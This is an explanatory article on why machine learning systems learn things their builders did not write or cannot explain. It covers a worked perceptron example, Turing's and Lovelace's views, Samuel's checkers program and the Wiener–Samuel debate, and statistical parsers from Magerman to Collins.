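# Unexpected abilities of machine learning systems, and why programmers often cannot explain what their models learned

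## What does it mean for a program to learn something its programmer did not write?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people build programs that get better at a task by adjusting numbers in response to examples or practice. Instead of working out how to do the task and writing down the steps, as in ordinary programming, a person writes a procedure for adjusting the numbers. Running it produces a working program whose detailed rules no person chose. Since the 1950s, such programs have repeatedly done things that their builders had not expected or could not explain. Examples include a checkers program on an early IBM computer, programs that analysed the grammar of sentences, and present-day language models.

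Computers follow instructions exactly, so in what sense can a program contain anything its programmer did not put there? A very small example is enough to answer this.

### A rule nobody typed

Suppose someone wants to separate spam from ordinary e-mail using the number of links in each message and the number of times it mentions the recipient by name. A programmer could write a rule by hand, such as "three or more links means spam". The programmer would have a reason for choosing three, though it might be a bad reason.

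The learned version starts as a formula with blanks:

score = (a × links) + (b × mentions) + c

A score above zero means spam. The numbers a, b and c are the *parameters*, or *weights*, and the formula with particular numbers filled in is a *model*. *Training* is the automatic adjustment of the parameters, and the *training objective* is whatever score the adjustment improves. Here the objective is to make fewer mistakes on some messages that a person has already labelled:

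| Message | Links | Mentions of name | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | spam |
| B | 2 | 2 | ordinary |
| C | 1 | 0 | spam |
| D | 0 | 1 | ordinary |

The training procedure, the perceptron rule from the late 1950s, is short. If the model classifies a message correctly, the rule changes nothing. If the model misses a spam message, the rule adds the message's number of links to a, its number of mentions to b, and 1 to c. If the model labels an ordinary message as spam, the rule subtracts that message's number of links from a, its number of mentions from b, and 1 from c.

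All three parameters start at zero. Message A scores 0, which is not above zero, so the model misses it, and a becomes 3, b stays at 0 and c becomes 1. Then comes message B, and this is the whole of one training step:

- Score: (3 × 2) + (0 × 2) + 1 = 7, so the model calls B spam. The label is "ordinary", so this is a mistake.
- New a: 3 − 2 = 1
- New b: 0 − 2 = −2
- New c: 1 − 1 = 0

With these values C scores 1 and D scores −2, both correct, and a second pass through A and B finds no more mistakes, so training ends. The finished rule is that a message is spam if it has more than twice as many links as mentions of the recipient's name. The programmer typed only the instructions for when to add and when to subtract, somebody labelled four messages, and the arithmetic produced the "twice".

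Training could also have produced a different rule. If the model is shown B before A and everything else stays the same, training ends at a = 2, b = −3, c = 0, and a message counts as spam when it has more than one and a half times as many links as mentions. Both rules sort all four messages correctly, but they disagree about a message with five links and three mentions, and the four examples give no way to tell which rule is right. This is one reason to keep some labelled examples out of training and try the finished model on them. Such a *held-out test* estimates how often the model will be right on new messages of the same sort, but it does not explain the model's answers.

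The e-mail model amounts to a single unit. A *neural network* has many units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum, applies a non-linear step (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the result on. Every weight in the e-mail model except c multiplies something that a person named in advance, but most weights in a large network multiply the outputs of other units, which nobody named. This is much of the reason large models are so much harder to understand.

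### Four gaps in an explanation, and three sources of surprise

"Nobody knows how it works" can mean at least four things. A programmer may be unable to say what the model learned, why training produced that rather than something else, how the model reached a particular answer, or when it will fail.

Even in the toy case, answering one of these questions does not answer the others. What the e-mail model learned fits in one line, and it reaches an answer with two multiplications and a sum. Why training produced this rule is a little harder to explain. Anyone can replay the steps, but part of the explanation is that A happened to come before B. The parameters are almost no help in predicting when the model will fail. If spammers start putting the recipient's name in every message five times, the model will let them through, and nobody could have foreseen this from a, b and c, because it depends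 on what spammers do. Conversely, someone who has never looked at the parameters can estimate the error rate well from a held-out test.

Surprise also has more than one source. Sometimes a person knows every rule and every input but has not worked out what follows from them, as with the "twice". Sometimes the person does not know what was in the training data. If all the ordinary messages came from one office whose software inserts the recipient's name automatically, then b mostly measures the effect of that software, which will surprise anyone who collected the messages without reading them. And sometimes the person had a mistaken theory of the task, such as believing that links give spam away and names are irrelevant. People learn something about e-mail in general only from this last kind of surprise. More calculation would have prevented the first kind, and reading the messages would have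 prevented the second, but a person can do plenty of both and still hold a mistaken theory.

### Lovelace and Turing

The argument over whether machines can surprise anyone is older than electronic computers. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

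The mathematician Alan Turing discussed this objection to thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could do more, and that her remark did not rule out a later machine that learned. To a sharper version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency". This happened because he did not calculate enough, or because he calculated in a hurry, assuming for instance that the voltage in one place must equal the voltage in another, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment was done. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

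This is a good reply, but it covers only consequences that nobody has calculated. A bridge or a tax table can surprise people in the same way, and an engineer who is wrong about a voltage can check it.

Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. The program was opaque only to people who could not see its instructions, which Turing had on paper.

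Turing also proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. He had tried this on one "child-machine" and taught it a few things, but by methods he called too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The rest of the sentence, which is quoted less often, adds that the teacher may still be able, to some extent, to predict the pupil's behaviour. So Turing had already distinguished prediction from explanation in 1950. He expected the ignorance to be greatest in the later education of a machine of well-tried design, which suggests that he attributed it more to the accumulated teaching than to any novelty in the machine. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer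 aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and even that takes a struggle.

Earlier in the paper, when deciding what should count as a machine, Turing wanted to allow for one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He then restricted his question to digital computers for a separate reason, to exclude a person grown from a single cell, but the learning machine fits that earlier description well.

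Turing expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the e-mail example, the add-or-subtract procedure is like the constitution, and a, b and c are like ordinary laws. Lovelace's sentence is true of the procedure but misleading about a, b and c.

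### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked for some years in his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. He showed it on television in February 1956 and published a long account of it in July 1959. The details matter because the dispute that followed was about exactly this kind of machine.

The program chose moves by looking ahead. It generated the possible sequences of moves, usually at least three deep, scored the positions at the end, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Like the smaller e-mail model, the scoring formula was a weighted sum of features, in this case features of the board. Samuel wrote 38 of these features, which he called terms, including mobility, control of the centre and threats of a fork. The formula used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.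 The advantage in pieces was counted separately, with a weight that Samuel set and the program could not change.

A program needs some signal of error to learn, but during a game no one tells it which moves were mistakes. Samuel's program got this signal by looking ahead. A score computed after searching several moves deep should be more trustworthy than one computed from the current board alone, so the program compared the score it had saved at its previous move with the searched score for the current position. Samuel called the difference *delta*. If delta was positive, the earlier score had been too low, and the terms that had raised it presumably deserved more weight; if delta was negative, the score had been too high, and the terms that had lowered it presumably deserved more weight.

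The program set each term's weight from a running record of how well the sign of the term's contribution agreed with the sign of delta. The term with the best record got the largest weight, and the others got less in proportion to their records. If a term's record turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign. Weights were powers of two, so small differences in the record became large differences in weight. After each move, the program gave a mark to the term with the weakest record. When a term reached a set number of marks, usually eight, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and brought in another.

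Samuel had the program practice by playing both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost about three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a deliberately crude way to get it unstuck. To measure progress, Samuel could switch the learning off and have Alpha follow games from books, counting how many legal moves it rated below the master's choice (L) and how many above (H). The score (L − H)/(L + H) is 1 when the program always prefers the master's move. This resembles a held-out test, because Samuel made sure the program did not treat the book moves as good examples to copy.

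The first 28 games were erratic. At least 20 different terms held the top weight, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel later worked out some of the reasons. Bad play by opponents had misled the program, new terms had become dominant on too little evidence, and the program had credited positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the quiet moves before them. He changed the procedure and ran a second series, which was much steadier. After 13 or 14 games, the program had identified many terms that had started with the wrong sign.

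Samuel could say what his program had learned, because he printed it. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the weight largest in magnitude, minus 262,144, belonged to a term that combined mobility and control of the centre. The second largest, plus 65,536, was for kings in the centre. Anyone can read this list because Samuel had supplied the terms. He distinguished his method from what he called the neural-net approach, which starts from a randomly connected network. He thought that approach might one day give general-purpose learning but was a long way from practical use.

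Samuel could not derive the weights from an understanding of the game. He wrote that apparently no one knew enough about checkers to specify a proper set of independent terms. He had failed to pin down some of the concepts that experts seemed to use, and had found some useful terms more or less by accident. No one would have guessed where the program was weak, either. It played a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel nonetheless concluded that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it, who in this case was Samuel himself. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* rates the program as able to defeat novices easily, and records that its fame left a false impression that checkers was a solved game.

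### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used IBM's checkers machines to challenge the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People took comfort from this assumption because it implied that a machine must stay under its makers' control. Wiener said that checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play had escaped the "completely effective control" of the person who made them. However rigid the list of factors the programmer supplied, he might not foresee the program's tactics or how it would weight those factors.

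He mainly argued that programming of this kind removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and that people may not regain that understanding in time. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But if a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may be able to switch it off and still not know that they should. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because no information comes back about the position of the limbs. His worst case was a learning machine that directs a nuclear war after training on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules while sacrificing everything else.

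Samuel published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, on 16 September 1960, defending the assumption Wiener had attacked. In passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, unless it malfunctions, outputs only what people have put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer also specified, and that it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as the machine.

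Samuel's own program is good evidence for this. He gave it the aim of getting ahead in pieces, and learning could not change that aim's sign or weight in the score. He noted in 1959 that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces and, with learning, got better at losing them. Mobility and control of the centre were subsidiary aims in the sense he described, because they affected the score only as far as his written procedure found that they correlated with success. He had also tried and failed to find a satisfactory way for the program to invent scoring terms of its own. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His view had not softened by 1981. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had attributed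 the danger of machines to human "stupidities and shortcomings", not to any independent will.

In much of this exchange, Samuel and Wiener are addressing different questions. Samuel was answering a question about where a machine's purposes come from, and he seems right about that, at least for his program. But Wiener's argument does not require a machine with a will. His genies and enchanted brooms are frightening because they do exactly what someone asked, which is nearly how Samuel describes a computer. Wiener claimed that the designer loses track of what the machine is doing, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" does not answer that claim. The correct signs of the terms did follow from the rules of checkers and Samuel's procedure, but Samuel still had to learn them from the machine.

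Wiener also overstated his case. "Escape" is a strong word for what had happened, because Samuel could print the weights, stop the program and restore an earlier version by hand. Wiener's point about speed holds up better. By Samuel's timings, the machine could score perhaps two or three thousand positions in the half-minute it took to choose a move, and nobody could have checked them during the game. This does not matter in checkers, but whether it matters elsewhere depends on what the machine is connected to, which was Wiener's real subject.

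### Programs that lost their authors

In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the cliché about a computer doing only what its programmers tell it to do had "begun to wear thin". One of his examples was a theorem-proving program that involved no learning. It had shown that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle as congruent to its own mirror image. Good thought some such proofs were better than the ones the programmers would have found. He also repeated a definition he had proposed in 1959, that people will tend to say a machine has made a *judgement* when it reaches a decision whose logic its designers and programmers did not fully understand. He expected such judgements to arise from reinforcement, meaning training by reward.

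Ten years later the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, quoted Wiener's passage about understanding that arrives too late and said that this was now happening. Most of his examples, however, were very large programs that people had written by hand rather than learning machines. They included the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams built these programs over many years out of whatever techniques worked, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. No one person or small group could say how they worked, and hardly anyone dared to change them because any substantial change was likely to break the whole program. Weizenbaum contrasted them with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics based on explicit theory. Unless there is a bug, someone who doubts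 a Mathlab result can argue about the mathematics behind it, but someone who doubts a patchwork program's output has no such theory to dispute.

Programmers, then, can also end up with a program that nobody understands when they write it by hand. But somebody wrote each line of Weizenbaum's patchworks, presumably for a reason, and a later team with enough patience and good enough records might recover it. Nobody ever had a reason for setting the top weight in Samuel's formula to minus 262,144, so anyone who wants to explain that value has to work out the explanation for the first time, after training.

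## Why did trained parsers beat grammars written by experts?

A *parser* is a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, meaning which words form phrases and how the phrases fit together. When experts write a grammar for a parser, they have a reason for every rule. In the early 1990s, parsers trained on examples began to outperform those that used handwritten grammars, although the builders of the trained parsers could explain much less about why they produced a particular answer.

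Parsing is hard mainly because sentences are ambiguous in ways that people hardly notice. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a doctoral thesis that grew out of work at IBM, gives this pair:

- Print the file in the buffer.
- Print the file on the printer.

"In the buffer" identifies which file to print, so it belongs with the noun "file", while "on the printer" specifies where to print it, so it belongs with the verb. Both sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, so a parser needs more information to tell them apart. Such choices also multiply, and one grammar that Magerman worked with produced thousands of analyses for each sentence after he removed the rules for choosing among them.

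### Choosing by hand

That grammar belonged to PUNDIT, a language-processing system at the company Unisys. It had core rules for which phrases were possible and restrictions that blocked those rules in particular circumstances. A restriction might stop the parser from joining a verb to a prepositional phrase if the verb was "eat" and the preposition was "of". Developers of some other systems set numerical preferences by hand instead.

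Grammarians arrived at such restrictions by reading many sentences and changing the rules whenever the parser made a mistake. As Magerman pointed out, a change that fixed a new sentence could break an old one, and nobody had reason to expect the process to end. At Unisys it became a full-time job, because every new subject area needed substantially different restrictions. Nobody else could have reproduced the work, since the only procedure was "Look at a lot of sentences." Even then, Sharman, Jelinek and Mercer wrote in *Generating a grammar for statistical training* that hand-written grammars were often incomplete, missing some correct analyses, and usually highly ambiguous, allowing a great many wrong ones.

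Magerman and Mitch Marcus of the University of Pennsylvania tried replacing the PUNDIT restrictions with probabilities. They trained a model on 1,100 correctly parsed sentences from a system that gave directions, and it chose the correct analysis for 35 of 40 test sentences. The Unisys grammarians had doubted that it could place *gaps*, such as the empty noun phrase their grammar put after "love" in "Whom does Mary love?", where the object would normally stand. They presumed that this depended on meaning, but the model used only parts of speech and neighbouring phrases. This looks like the most instructive kind of surprise, in which an expert's theory of the task turns out to be wrong. The evidence is weak, however, because the sentences were simple and Magerman admitted that he had tested on the same ones over and over.

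### Reading a grammar off a treebank

A *treebank* is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand. The best known is the Penn Treebank. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini report that the project marked the main phrases in about 3 million words of text between 1989 and 1996.

Every marked phrase is an example of a rule. If the annotators mark "print the file on the printer" as a verb phrase made up of a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, they have supplied one example of the rule VP → V NP PP. (VP, NP and PP stand for the three kinds of phrase, and V for a verb.) A program can collect all the rules in a treebank and count them, and the result is a *treebank grammar*. The probability of a rule is its share of all the rules with the same left side:

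probability of (A → B C) = count of (A → B C) ÷ count of all rules that begin "A →"

The probability of an analysis is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the parser picks the most probable analysis.

Here are some invented counts for the three rules that matter to Magerman's pair:

| Rule | Count | All rules with the same left side | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP → V NP PP | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
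| VP → V NP | 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| NP → NP PP | 400 | 4,000 | 0.1 |

Attaching "on the printer" to the verb takes the first rule. Attaching it to "the file" takes the second and third together. Both analyses use the same rules for the insides of "the file" and "on the printer", so those cancel, leaving:

- Attached to the verb: 0.2
- Attached to the noun: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The parser correctly attaches the phrase to the verb, at odds of four to one, but it also wrongly attaches "in the buffer" to the verb at the same odds. Because the rules mention only categories, counting more examples would not make the parser treat the two sentences differently.

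The obvious remedy is to count words as well. In *Statistical Parsing with a Context-free Grammar and Word Statistics*, Charniak (1997) reports that the rule for making a noun phrase from an adjective and a plural noun had a probability of 0.0255 overall in his training text, but 0.1875 when the main word of the phrase was "profits". But many word combinations never appear in the training text. Charniak had about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, and "profits" was never the subject of "rose". His parser therefore blended the counts for particular words with counts for groups of similar words and for whole categories.

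### The contest at IBM

The IBM researchers had come to parsing from speech recognition, where trained models had already replaced hand-written rules. Magerman hoped to do the same in parsing. His opponent was a colleague, Ezra Black, who had spent most of a decade refining a grammar and did not believe in Magerman's approach. Both had access to the same training data, sentences from IBM computer manuals that annotators had parsed by hand.

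Magerman's parser, SPATTER, had no grammar. It built an analysis from the words upwards by making small decisions about which part of speech a word is, whether a word or phrase begins, continues or ends a larger phrase, and what to call the resulting phrase. It took the probabilities for each decision from a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the words and the structure built so far.

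Magerman supplied the pool of possible questions, and training chose which ones to use and in what order. At each branch, the training procedure tried the available questions on the examples and kept the one that most reduced the uncertainty about the right decision. The measure of uncertainty was *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here each p is the share of examples for which a given decision is right. Entropy is 0 if the same decision is always right and 1 if two decisions are right equally often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 prepositional phrases attach to a noun and 40 to a verb. The entropy is 0.97. The question "Is the preposition *of*?" might separate out 40 phrases that all attach to nouns, leaving 20 that attach to nouns and 40 to verbs. The average entropy across the 100 phrases is then 0.55. A question about the length of the sentence might leave a 60:40 mixture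 on both sides, so the entropy would stay at 0.97. Training would therefore choose the question about "of" and then repeat the process within each branch. The shares at the end of a branch become the probabilities for any new case that arrives there.

Magerman trained SPATTER on 28,000 sentences, used another 2,800 to adjust the probabilities, and tested it on 1,473 that he had kept out of training. On the crossing-brackets measure, Black's grammar scored 69% and SPATTER 78%. (The thesis's preface gives these as scores for the whole test set, but its results chapter limits them to sentences of 25 words or fewer.)

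A phrase in a parser's output *crosses* a phrase in the treebank if the two overlap and neither contains the other. If the annotators marked [A B] [C D] and the parser produced [A B C], the parser's phrase crosses [C D] because it contains C but not D. The scores are percentages of sentences without a crossing. This test is forgiving, since a parser that marked no phrases would score 100%. It would also miss the wrong phrase "the file on the printer", which crosses nothing because it contains both "the file" and "on the printer" whole. Magerman called the measure misguided and used it only because it was the only one in the published results for Black's grammar.

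So the nine-point lead does not settle much by itself. Both parsers used statistics, since Black's grammar already had trained probabilities for its rules. An earlier experiment at IBM, which *Towards History-based Grammars*, by Black, Jelinek and colleagues, also describes, gives a better idea of where the hand-written grammar fell short. The group kept the grammar and changed only how the parser chose among its analyses. By Magerman's account, on 760 sentences of 7 to 17 words, the grammar's proposals included the correct analysis 90% of the time. The parser chose it 60% of the time using only rule probabilities, and 75% of the time after the group added a richer model that took account of words and surrounding structure.

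The grammarian described what English allows rather well, but his grammar was much worse at picking out what a writer probably meant. Counting had a clear advantage there, because an expert can notice that both attachments are possible but would struggle to say how much more likely one is after each of several thousand words.

### What the winner could not explain

Magerman did not think he had solved parsing. Only about 35% of SPATTER's analyses matched the annotators' exactly, or just under half if he ignored mistakes about parts of speech. Two of the annotators' own analyses of the same sentence agreed only about half the time. But they had checked the test sentences more carefully and reached over 90% agreement on those, so human inconsistency explains only a small part of the shortfall.

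The errors were hard to diagnose in a parser with hundreds of thousands of parameters. One test sentence was an instruction to press "the carriage restore key" to advance the paper. SPATTER tagged "restore" as a verb and then, to fit the rest of the sentence, labelled "key to advance the paper to the next form" a relative clause. It also found the correct analysis, but gave it a probability of 0.023, against 0.029 for the wrong one. Magerman could trace the error. The wrong analysis required several improbable decisions, but together they were not improbable enough to outweigh the low probability of the correct part of speech for "restore". That explains this one answer, but not which parameters to change or what else would go wrong if someone changed them.

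Magerman was also surprised that SPATTER did better when it couldn't use the words themselves. Given the correct part of speech for every word, it matched 46.2% of the analyses exactly with the words and 50.8% without them. He suggested that a model with fewer possible inputs was easier to train, or that his way of encoding words as strings of yes-or-no answers was uninformative and had led the decision trees to pick up coincidences. He had built the parser and could run any experiment on it that his computers could handle, but he was still guessing at the reason.

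He also changed his mind about linguists. He had wanted to show that statistics could replace them completely, and he had deliberately kept his own contribution small. His table for finding the most important word in each phrase took him most of an hour. By the end he thought that linguistic knowledge was crucial and that SPATTER's questions were too crude. SPATTER could not, for example, apply what it had learned about some singular nouns to their plurals. He concluded that people are good at identifying what matters to a decision but bad at working out how to weigh it, so grammarians should supply the criteria and leave the weighing to training. Samuel had divided the work the same way for checkers, where he wrote the terms and the program set their weights.

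Magerman conceded that his crude questions might have been enough with 10,000 times more data. But he joked that anyone who could get half a billion sentences annotated by hand could simply use the annotators instead of a parser. He did not consider training on unannotated text, which is how neural language models later avoided the need for so much hand annotation.

### A grammar nobody wrote

In *Tree-Bank Grammars*, Charniak (1996) tested the simplest alternative to SPATTER's elaborate design. He read the rules off the Penn Treebank's *Wall Street Journal* text, counted how often each appeared, and used them to parse. The resulting grammar beat every other parser he knew of that used only parts of speech and ignored the words. The common wisdom had been that such grammars did not perform well, though Charniak knew of no published figures.

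Researchers score a parser like this by comparing its phrases with the annotators'. *Precision* is the percentage of the parser's phrases that are in the treebank, and *recall* is the percentage of the treebank's phrases that the parser found. The *F-score* combines them as 2PR ÷ (P + R), so a parser cannot get a high score by marking everything or almost nothing. *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar* (Krotov, Hepple and colleagues) gives Charniak's 1996 figures as around 80% for both precision and recall. But the result depends on the test. In Charniak's 1997 experiments, a parser that used only rule probabilities had a recall of 71.2% and a precision of 75.3% on sentences of up to 40 words, for an F-score of about 73.

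That was far from the best available. When Charniak let the probability of each rule depend on the main word of the phrase and on the type of phrase above it, the F-score rose to about 83. His other additions, including statistics from 30 million words of unannotated newspaper text, raised it only to about 87. On the same test, SPATTER scored about 85 and a parser by Michael Collins about 86. The treebank grammar still did remarkably well for a method that needed no hand-written rules and no complicated training.

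The common wisdom was understandable, because a treebank grammar looks dreadful. Krotov and colleagues extracted more than 17,000 rules from the Penn Treebank, and the number was still climbing after a million words. Many were rules no linguist would write. One builds a noun phrase from article, noun, conjunction, article, noun (as in "the cat and the dog"), where two general rules would be enough. So they tried deleting any rule that a combination of other rules could replace. This never makes a sentence impossible to parse, and it reduced one version of the grammar from 15,421 rules to 1,122. But recall fell from about 71% to 31%, and precision from about 78% to 19%.

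In the printer example, VP → V NP PP is redundant by the same standard, because VP → V NP and NP → NP PP can cover the same words. Without it, the parser can still analyse "print the file on the printer", but only by attaching "on the printer" to "the file". Such rules preserve information about which structures people actually use, even though a grammar can cover every sentence without them. But many of these rules were unnecessary. When Krotov and colleagues dropped every rule that had occurred only once, the grammar shrank by more than half and the scores hardly changed.

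### Is prediction enough?

The linguist Noam Chomsky had objected to this approach long before it worked. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), he wrote that probabilistic models gave "no particular insight" into some basic problems of syntax. Brill and Mooney date the decline of an earlier, data-driven kind of linguistics to his work of that period. By 2011, when he spoke at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, trained models dominated language technology. He granted them some successes, but said their builders counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he called new in the history of science.

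The computer scientist Peter Norvig replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He showed that some of Chomsky's older arguments applied only to particular models. Chomsky had said that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although an English speaker would never have encountered either. He argued that statistics on past sentences therefore could not tell them apart. Norvig trained a crude word-sequence model on books published before 1955, and it assigned the grammatical version about 10,000 times the probability of the reversed one. A model can assign a sensible probability to a sentence that was not in its training data by using the parts that were, much as Charniak's parser did with "profits rose".

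Norvig took the complaint about insight more seriously. He agreed that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting them one at a time, and that engineering success is evidence for a scientific model but does not prove it. He also argued that a simple, memorable theory can be wrong. In a trillion words of English, the spelling rule "I before E" is right about 79% of the time, and adding "except after C" lowers its accuracy to about 75%. Norvig conceded that a model of all four-letter sequences might be far more accurate than either version of the rule, yet people might still learn little about spelling from it. He suggested learning from such a model indirectly, by studying where it succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data.

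Norvig seems right that this can produce real knowledge. The IBM group changed one part of a parser, saw what happened to its score, and learned that choosing between analyses was a bigger problem than listing them. Krotov and colleagues learned what the untidy rules were worth in the same way. Chomsky's phrase "unanalyzed data" fits these parsers badly, because people who knew grammar had analysed every training sentence, phrase by phrase. The trained parsers won partly because experts are better at identifying a sentence's structure than at writing general rules for finding it.

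But Chomsky was asking how people come to know a language, and a parser's score does not show that. Children do not learn from sentences with the phrases marked, as these parsers did. Even a parser whose output always matched the annotators' could work in a way that no person does.

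## Did the builders of statistical parsers know why they worked?

The parser that Michael Collins built in the 1990s is a good case for this question because it became one of the most widely used of its time and other researchers later analyzed it in unusual detail. For several years, most people who built statistical parsers attributed much of the parsers' success to statistics on pairs of words. They were largely wrong, and the first explanation of their mistake was also largely wrong.

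### How Collins's parser worked

The parser labels every phrase with its *head word*, the word that matters most to the phrase's grammar. It finds the head word with a table of rules adapted from Magerman's. *Head-Driven Statistical Models for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins, 2003) gives the example "Last week IBM bought Lotus", where "bought" is the head word of both "bought Lotus" and the whole sentence, and "week" is the head word of "last week".

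With head words attached, the treebank rule S → NP NP VP (S stands for a sentence) becomes:

S(bought) → NP(week) NP(IBM) VP(bought)

A parser cannot simply count rules like this, because very few of them turn up often enough in a million words. Collins therefore split each rule into a chain of smaller choices, starting at the head and working outwards. Given a sentence headed by "bought", the model assigns a probability to each of these:

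- The head phrase is a VP.
- The nearest phrase to its left is an NP headed by "IBM".
- The next phrase to the left is an NP headed by "week".
- Nothing else comes on the left.
- Nothing comes on the right.

The probability of the rule is the product of the five. The choices on either side also depend on distance, meaning whether the new phrase would be right next to the head and whether a verb would come between them. Model 2, a fuller version, first chooses which *complements* the head needs, such as the object and the clause that usually follow "told". Linguists call this list a *subcategorization frame*.

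Pairs of words come in at the second and third choices, where the model has to estimate how likely "IBM" is as the subject of "bought". Like Charniak's parser, Collins's blends specific estimates with coarser ones:

- e₁: how often "IBM" fills this position when the head word is "bought"
- e₂: how often "IBM" fills it when the head word is any past-tense verb
- e₃: how often a proper noun is "IBM", wherever it occurs

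The blend is:

e = λ₁e₁ + (1 − λ₁)(λ₂e₂ + (1 − λ₂)e₃)

Falling back on coarser statistics in this way is called *backing off*. The weight λ₁ is f₁ ÷ (f₁ + 5u₁), where f₁ is the number of times the specific context occurs in the training text and u₁ is the number of different outcomes it has there. The weight is high for a context that often occurs with the same few outcomes, and zero for one that never occurs, in which case the parser relies on the coarser estimates alone.

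The word "told" shows what this achieves. It heads 147 verb phrases in the training text, in 26 different patterns, so a parser that predicted the whole pattern at once would give its statistics on "told" a weight of 147 ÷ (147 + 130), or 0.53. But most of the variety comes from optional extras and punctuation. Only five subcategorization frames occur with "told", so predicting the frame alone raises the weight to 0.85. Collins therefore had a clear reason to make the frame a separate choice. The model can then rely heavily on its statistics for what "told" requires and less on those for the rest of the phrase.

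Model 2 had 88.5% recall and 88.7% precision on newspaper sentences of up to 40 words, about a percentage point better than Charniak's 1997 parser.

### Taking the word pairs out

In 1996 Collins had called information about words "crucial to attachment decisions" in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*. This was a natural belief, because in Magerman's two sentences about printing a file, a parser can tell only from the words where the last phrase belongs. Researchers came to think of word pairs as a stand-in for meaning, which could override a purely grammatical preference.

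Gildea (2001) tested this in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* by removing the pairs. He rebuilt the simpler version of Collins's parser and deleted the most specific of the three estimates, so that the parser predicted each new word without using the head word it went with. The F-score fell by only 0.45 points. The result was surprising but not conclusive, because Gildea's copy made about 17% more errors than the original before he removed anything, and the pairs might matter more in the original.

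In *Intricacies of Collins' Parsing Model*, Bikel (2003) found out why copies of the parser scored lower than the original. Working only from what Collins had published, he got an F-score of 88.91 on the treebank section researchers used for development, where the original scored 89.97. He then studied Collins's code and its output, questioned Collins, and identified more than 30 unpublished details. With these included, his copy scored 90.01. Leaving them all out raised the error by 11%, about as much as removing the subcategorization frames or the check for an intervening verb, both of which Collins had described at length.

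Some of the details were accidents. The training program skipped 120 sentences with very large trees, for what a comment in the code called "odd historical reasons", and putting them back changed the score by 0.03. According to Collins's thesis, the parser treated words occurring fewer than five times as unknown, but the threshold in the code was six. When Bikel switched to five and also replaced a peculiar way of handling unknown words with the obvious one, the score rose very slightly. The largest single effect Bikel reported came from the coarsest word estimate, which Collins had calculated by pooling words from both sides of the head. Without this pooling, the score fell to 89.28. The formula for the weights was also incomplete, because the code ignored the number of different outcomes for subcategorization frames. The weight for "told" was actually 147 ÷ (147 + 5), or 0.97.

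As with Weizenbaum's patchwork programs, a person had written these details and a determined colleague could recover them. But other researchers had been trying to explain the parser's success from a description that left out much of the parser.

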